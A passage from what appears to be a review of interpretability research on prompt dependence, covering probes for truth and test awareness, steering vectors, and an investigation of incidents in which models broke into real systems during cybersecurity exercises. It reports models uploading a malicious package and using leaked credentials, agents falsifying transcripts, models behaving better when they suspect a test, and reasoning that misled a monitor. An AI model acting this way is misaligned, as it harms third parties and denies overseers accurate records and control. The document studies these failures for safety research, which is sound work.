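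Next, they trained two simple classifiers to predict failure, one on the top 100 features and the other on the 768 raw activations in the residual stream. They measured each by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The features reached 0.927 and the raw activations 0.929, so the features' predictive power is not evidence that the autoencoder had isolated the cause.

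Feature 17,491 alone reached an AUROC of 0.839, but searching the prompts for the word "keys" works about as well. That search flags 42 of the 61 failures (68.9%) and does not flag 236 of the 239 successes (98.7%), which gives an AUROC of (0.689 + 0.987) / 2 = 0.838.

They also repeated the audit with five random seeds, each of which produced a new set of prompts. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one run, so a researcher can't single it out as the signal for failure. This control is weak evidence about whether the feature matters, though, because the top features had similar effects. The features that ranked first in the other four runs had ranked second, third and fifth in the original run, with effects within about 5% of the top feature's. Several features apparently respond to the same word, and the choice of prompts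 determines which ranks first.

When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the "keys" prompts, the number of features with a statistically significant difference fell from 146 to 5, so nearly all of the apparent internal signs of failure had come from prompts about one object.

The scoring may explain why that object was so hard. A prompt counted as a failure unless the model's first word was the right name. After "gave the keys to", a natural next word is "the", as in "the keys to the house". GPT-2 small could have written "the" and still given "Mary" a higher probability than "John", with the circuit that Wang and colleagues described working normally. Their 99.3% success rate came from comparing only the two names. Measuring the same logit difference on the 45 prompts would show whether the model ranked the wrong name higher on any of them.

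### Probes for truth and lies

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, so if the true and false examples also differ in prompt format, it may learn the format instead of truth.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters, like "a staunch conspiracy theorist". Most of the earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But the system prompt alone was enough to tell which answers were false, so the researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

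They also built a test in which telling the truth conflicts with following instructions. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's answer is either "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. The table gives AUROC for several of the probes. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false answers as more truthful than true ones.

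| How researchers trained the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| On replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| On facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| On true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| On honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
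| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the earlier probes still worked when the system prompt was the same, but they did worst on the brackets test. They seem to respond strongly to whether the model is following instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data.

The new probe's training data included questions for which the system prompt required a wrong answer, so the model couldn't both obey and answer truthfully. Its perfect score on the brackets test is therefore partly expected. Its score of 0.976 with the 15 characters is better evidence, because none of them appeared in its training data. In Gemma 4 31B, however, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones but only 0.171 with the characters. Something else must have caused the low score, and the researchers haven't identified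 it.

The probes may have been right about what the characters believe. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, so a probe that accurately detects a conspiracy theorist's beliefs scores badly. The brackets test avoids this problem because it involves no character.

Even a short question before a statement changes what a truth probe learns. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without "Is the following correct?" in front. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions the two probes learned for simple facts were almost perpendicular. Probes trained without the question also did much worse at some layers when the question was added.

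The second result matters more than the first, because perpendicular probes can agree on every example. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe that uses only the first number is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, yet both classify every statement correctly.

Poulis and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences like the one about Paris was nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind, but almost always wrong on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences at an early layer would have wrongly concluded that the probe was an excellent detector of truth.

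In these cases, the probe may have learned the wrong direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ruled out that explanation by retraining the probes on the altered text. They added typos, reordered sentences in the style of Yoda and translated statements into French and Spanish. In the ten models they tested, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became more surprising to the model. This suggests that the information itself gets weaker or harder to read. Some of the loss may have a more ordinary cause, since heavy typos can make a statement unreadable and a small model may know less French than English.

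Truth probes aren't always this fragile. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, although statements with "or" were harder.

### Probes for awareness of being tested

If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, safety tests will be misleading. Several groups have therefore trained probes to detect this awareness, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages. But benchmark questions also look different from chat messages, so the probes may be detecting the format instead.

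Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from concept by having another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark-style questions. She trained one probe on the usual contrast and another on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both probes used activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the table shows how often each classified a prompt as a test.

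| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe evidently detects the layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

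*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) seems too generous in describing the second probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. Devbunova trained and tested the probe on prompts from the same four sources, so it could succeed by recognising the sources. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so the probe's score of 100% on such lines is easier to explain by their style.

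One remedy is to match the prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that share the same style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. This controls for layout, but researchers still have to choose the words that suggest a test.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much that choice matters. He wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped each pair around the same tasks. For each pair, he used the average difference in activations as the probe's direction. He scored the directions on a standard set of 400 prompts in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

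Other researchers had used scores like these to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. In Noël's experiment, the scores correlated positively with model size for 21 pairs of wordings and negatively for 15. Changing only the wording for ordinary use, while keeping the same announcement of a test, moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores.

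More test questions wouldn't fix this. With *k* wordings and *n* sets of questions, the reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×wording / *k* + σ²_model×question / *n* + σ²_rest / *kn*).

The term σ²_model is the variance due to real differences between models, and σ²_model×wording is the variance due to changes of wording affecting some models' scores more than others'. With one wording and unlimited questions, Noël's estimates give a reliability of 0.021, because adding questions does not shrink the wording term. With unlimited wordings and the original number of questions, the reliability rises to 0.541. If the models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine wordings would reach the conventional standard of 0.80.

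The 400 prompts are also flawed, because a classifier given only the words they contained separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.993. It relied on words such as "choice" and "would" on one side and "write" and "message" on the other. Noël also rebuilt versions of a published probe with randomly flipped labels, which made their directions meaningless. They still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. The published measure takes the best result across all layers and treats a reliably backwards probe the same as a correct one, so a meaningless direction can score well at some layer by chance.

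Four small models from one family are weak evidence for exact figures, but the correlation also changed sign in two other model families. An earlier finding that awareness scores rise with model size across 15 models still held after the only correction Noël could apply, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.56. These results don't rule out that models can tell when someone is testing them.

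### Steering vectors

Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually calculate such a steering vector from multiple-choice questions:

*v* = average over questions of (activation with the desired answer − activation with the other answer).

During a new run, they add *v*, scaled by a chosen strength, to the residual stream. They measure success by how much the desired answer's logit rises relative to the other answer's.

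Steering vectors often work on average, but they can fail on many individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B chat models. For several of the 40 behaviours they studied, the vector pushed the model's answer the wrong way on nearly half of the questions. Part of the variation between questions depended on whether the desired answer was option A or option B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No".

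Suppose a vector raises the logit of the desired answer by 1 and the logit of "A" by 2, whatever "A" stands for. The logit difference between the desired answer and the other answer then rises by 3 when the desired answer is A and falls by 1 when it is B. If the questions are split evenly between the two cases, the average effect is +1, which looks like success even though the difference moved in the wrong direction on half of the questions.

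Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer positions when they calculated the vectors, so balancing isn't enough to prevent a preference for one answer letter. The preferred letter varied between behaviours. The vectors carried over fairly well to prompts with new instructions, but for some behaviours a reasonable change to the prompt stopped them from working.

The prompts used to calculate a steering vector affect its direction more than how well it steers the model. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a given answer. In Llama 2 7B, vectors calculated from different prompt types for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no type clearly worked best. With every type, steering moved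 the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

So two researchers could find nearly unrelated directions for the same behaviour and each show that theirs works on average, but neither could claim to have found the model's own representation of it. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. This view is supported by the finding that steering vectors worked better for behaviours whose individual questions gave similar directions.

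### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that labelling a neuron by the texts that activate it most can be misleading. BERT is an older Google language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each of which they called a neuron.

Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences started with dates and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who saw only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron with confidence.

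Human annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, but the 25 neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. They saw patterns about as often (82%) for random directions, which have no reason to mean anything in particular, but only 14% of the time for sentences picked at random.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The ten sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share some property. The direction may have nothing to do with that property outside that small part of the collection.

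These neurons are coordinates of BERT's final activations, so the result doesn't directly contradict the recent claims about MLP neurons in Qwen models, but it supports testingthewaters's demand to repeat those tests on very different kinds of text.

### Cues missing from the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out the part of the prompt that changed the answer, so internal signals may still be needed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

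The exact rates depend on how the answers are judged. Three automatic classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers. But even the best model didn't mention the hint in about a tenth of cases, so a transcript that doesn't mention a cue is weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

### Controls for a claim about an internal signal

A researcher who says that a signal represents truth, awareness of a test or the cause of a failure should be able to report the results of these checks:

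1. **Separate the concept from the format.** Include true answers that break the requested format and false ones that follow it, or ordinary requests that look like benchmark questions.
2. **Try cheap alternatives.** A word search, the raw activations and a direction built from scrambled labels should all do clearly worse.
3. **Use several wordings and kinds of text.** Report the result for each one, because an average can hide a change of sign.
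4. **Test the original probe before retraining it.** If it fails on a new wording and a retrained one succeeds, the information is still there along a different direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting both, and taking activations from matching places in each prompt template, since counting tokens from the end can land on different words.
5. **Change the signal.** The answer should change in the predicted direction on most individual prompts, and random changes of the same size shouldn't have the same effect.

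A signal can pass the first four checks even if the model never uses it. It can also pass the last one for the wrong reason, such as when a steering vector works mainly by favouring the letter A. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared truth probes in 16 models on whether they were accurate, whether they worked on other data, and whether changing the activations along their directions affected the output. Only one type of probe met all three criteria. It was trained to distinguish more than two classes of statement, whereas the usual probes classify every statement as true or false.

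## Is complete reverse engineering still the aim?

Two leading interpretability teams no longer treat complete reverse engineering as their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to problems with measurable benefits, and Anthropic's team described a similar move on 3 December 2026. Other researchers, notably at Goodfire, think the original programme has better prospects than most of the field believes. Prompt dependence matters to this dispute because explaining one past answer involves only one prompt, while any guarantee about future answers must hold for prompts nobody has written yet.

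### DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that progress on ambitious reverse engineering, both their own and other people's, has been disappointing. They now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, prefer those where their skills give them an advantage, and check their progress on tasks with measurable results. They also say that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, such as large models acting as agents and reasoning at length.

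Poor results with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reported a test in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of a different kind from the training examples. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which calculates

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

from the activations *h*, with weights *w* learned from labelled examples. The alternative uses the autoencoder's feature activations *f* in place of *h*.

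The linear probes outperformed the features and needed little compute, although in theory the features should do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on raw activations can pick up any detail that happens to separate the training examples, whereas a feature for harmful intent should respond to the intent however the user phrases it. But the autoencoder calculates *f* from *h* alone, so it can't add information. It can only put the information into a more useful form, and it loses some in the process. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

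Other researchers got a similar result in a broader comparison, where ordinary probes did better on average in every setting they tried. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they argue that without a measurable improvement on some useful task, it isn't clear whether anyone is getting better at understanding models. They still think it's reasonable to work on more ambitious versions of the technique.

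Later evidence has also been unfavorable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. These figures are compatible. In a hypothetical case where one of ten features produced 71% of the variance, an autoencoder that found only that feature would explain 71% of the variance but recover 10% of the features.

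Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, think both sides of the argument about sparse autoencoders are partly right. They think autoencoders may well be the worse tool for acting on concepts that researchers can already name, but are especially powerful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Probes can't help find such concepts because they need labelled examples. This view seems a fair reading of the DeepMind result, which tested only acting on known concepts.

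In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, Nanda describes work at Anthropic that influenced him. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that in this work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but wrote in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers calculated directions in its activations from simple contrasts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" against "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. It took the misaligned action in 0 to 5% of cases under most settings, and in as many as 8 to 9% with some directions. Steering with random directions neither reduced mentions of tests nor increased misaligned actions.

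Anthropic's researchers did not need to find a circuit for this. Noël found that directions made from a pair of sentences are sensitive to the choice of sentences, and the directions used here also differed in their effects. Trying several directions and reporting the highest rate exaggerates the effect somewhat. The sensitivity matters less than usual here, because the researchers only wanted to know whether the score of zero depended on the model recognising a test, and apparently it did to some extent. The steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, and the researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

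### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the Anthropic team's old agenda as fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that is likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic science on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

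One reason is that written reasoning may be getting less useful for monitoring models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have done real damage, and people need to investigate why. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which contextual factors drove its decision.

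The two teams reached similar positions for different reasons. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed with the results of ambitious work, whereas Lindsey mostly describes a growing need for better tools. That need is not evidence that the tools work, so it also matters how much they contributed to an actual investigation.

### An investigation of real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them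 to enter a security company's live database.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model interpreted the same text differently depending on what came before it.

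The investigators tested which parts of the context mattered by editing a transcript at a chosen point and letting the model continue from there many times. This resembles activation patching, except that they changed text instead of activations. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
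|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Signs that the system is real, such as certificate details | Says the target may be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acts outside its sandbox in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is live on the public internet | Never uploads the package by the original route, though 22% of runs look for a simulated one |
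| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | Acts against the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target's system saying that access is not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour seems to have depended mainly on whether the attack looked authorised. The model was already treating the company as real, so more evidence of that had no effect. Moderate evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did.

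The position of a sentence mattered as well as its content. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the context, but in only 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. But the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the reminder being further back in the context. Replacing the three turns with unrelated text would have shown whether the model's own activity was the cause.

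They also looked inside the model. Their main tool came from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph:

*h* → description → *ĥ*.

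Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. It doesn't directly reward readable or truthful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

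In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description included wording about something being real, though the surrounding text had no such wording. The template lens found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model had doubts it didn't express.

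That caution is justified because the part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model, and copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the evidence real when they saw it out of context. The word "real" in a description might therefore come from the describer's own inference about details in the activation, such as a genuine web address, rather than from a belief the model held during the incident. Anthropic also warns that these descriptions can be made up.

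The investigators trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most, mainly because researchers have the most experience with them. But the follow-up answers changed with the phrasing of the question. "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" often got different replies, and Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was private, compared with 13% otherwise. Editing the transcripts gave the clearest evidence of what drove the behaviour, and it requires no access to a model's activations. None of the methods traced a circuit, and the investigators found no single root cause in training.

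Better internal tools could still have helped, but much of the problem had a simpler remedy than reading activations. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the talk of a simulation misled the monitor too. Once the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Outside investigators may have much less to work with than a company does. Henry describes the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry argues that activation monitoring would add a source of evidence that doesn't depend on what agents write. He cites Nanda's view that interpretability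 can be useful as one of several layers of defence even if it misses a lot, provided its mistakes differ from those of the other layers.

### The case for continuing

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set out an agenda for reverse engineering in three steps: divide a network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. They say these steps still need better concepts as well as better tools. They also treat understanding as a means to practical and scientific goals, so their agenda differs less from the newer priorities than it might seem. Lindsey and Nanda are among its many co-authors.

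Cammarata defends the original aim more confidently. He argues that the field gave up on neurons by mistake. If he is right, the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders are evidence against that method but not against the aim. Researchers could go back to studying neurons and circuits, with AI agents running far more experiments than people could.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the whole programme because of the DeepMind result. But it doesn't yet show that neurons would do better at the same kind of task, and the neurons Shone and Dunlap selected usually did worse than trained classifiers too. The approach has still attracted interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

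A better reason to continue is that the narrower approach depends on knowing what to look for. testingthewaters says the field's original motives included explaining known problems and predicting undiscovered ones, even in future models. Probes and investigations mainly serve the first purpose. Before its incidents, Anthropic had no test that combined mixed signals about reality with a task with no in-scope solution, and its pre-release checks gave no warning. In principle, someone who understood how Mythos 5 weighs evidence could have predicted the problem, but nobody has shown that such understanding is achievable.

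Interpretability also has uses outside safety for which a detector that scores well is not enough. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in a 2025 essay that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, and that AI can find patterns in DNA and protein data that give scientists little insight because nobody understands them.

### Are models too complex to explain?

The sharpest outside criticism is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott that responds partly to Amodei. They compare language models to the weather. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron, because systems with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts are easier to understand at a higher level.

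They also point out that a leading model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, the model presumably wouldn't need to be so large. The explanation will leave out the rare cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and adjusts them directly, without working out the underlying circuits. They think mechanistic research should continue with fewer resources, and that safety plans should assume it will fail.

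One reply is that nobody needs to hold a whole explanation in mind. Programmers work on software far too large to remember, because they can study one part and rely on it to behave the same way elsewhere. Olah's comparison with reverse engineering suggested that networks could be understood this way too. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* goes further and argues that networks already contain explanations, which researchers can extract. Evidence from rewording prompts is mixed on whether parts of a network behave consistently enough to be studied this way.

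A model's size is also a stronger argument against explaining the whole model than against explaining one answer. Perhaps no one can fully explain the weather, but a meteorologist can still explain why it rained this morning. However, some prompts make a model's answer much easier to explain than others, as the failures of attribution graphs show.

The essay's list of failures includes examples of prompt dependence. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a neuron in BERT that seemed to have one meaning until researchers looked at other text. They also cite the work on Chinchilla, where researchers spent months on one circuit and its components did worse when the task format changed "just slightly". This is a little unfair to Lieberum and colleagues, whose explanation still held when the formatting changed. It partly failed, but only when the answer labels were replaced, which is a larger change for a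 circuit that outputs a label.

Working at a higher level does not avoid the difficulty either. Representation engineering relies on directions much like those in truth probes and steering vectors, which often change with the prompts researchers use to find them. Finding a direction takes far less work than finding a circuit, but researchers still need to test it on other wordings, as they would a circuit.

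### One incident or every wording

When investigators study an incident, they already have the prompt. Their explanation of the Mythos 5 incident doesn't have to hold for a differently worded exercise, so a circuit that applied only to that transcript would be acceptable. They still have to vary the context to find out which parts of it mattered, but they can choose a few variations that separate the likely causes.

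Even then, one transcript can mislead. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack just after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and never did with a fictitious name. The real name evidently made stopping possible but not likely. Nobody could have learned this from the original transcript, which suggests that recognising the name made the model stop.

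A promise about future behaviour is harder to support by testing, because tests cover only the kinds of prompt that someone tries. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). More tests can lower that chance, but only for similar prompts. In replays that covered only the next turn, Claude Opus 5 declined to continue in every sample from the Mythos 5 transcript and in almost none from the internal model's transcript. Both transcripts involve a model mistaking real systems for part of an exercise, and someone who had tried only one of them would have badly misjudged Opus 5.

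Complete reverse engineering was meant to let researchers draw conclusions about prompts they had never tried. It can't yet guarantee such conclusions, because current circuits often fail to transfer even between versions of one simple task. It could still do so if most wordings share a small number of mechanisms. That question therefore matters more to defenders of complete reverse engineering than to people investigating incidents.

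Monitoring falls somewhere in between. A monitor for unspoken misalignment has to work on conversations its developers have never seen, so they can't ignore the effects of wording. But it doesn't have to explain anything, and it can be useful with a known error rate. It is hard to measure that rate on text that differs from the training data in the right ways. For example, Devbunova's probe for awareness of testing looked almost perfect until she changed the prompt format.
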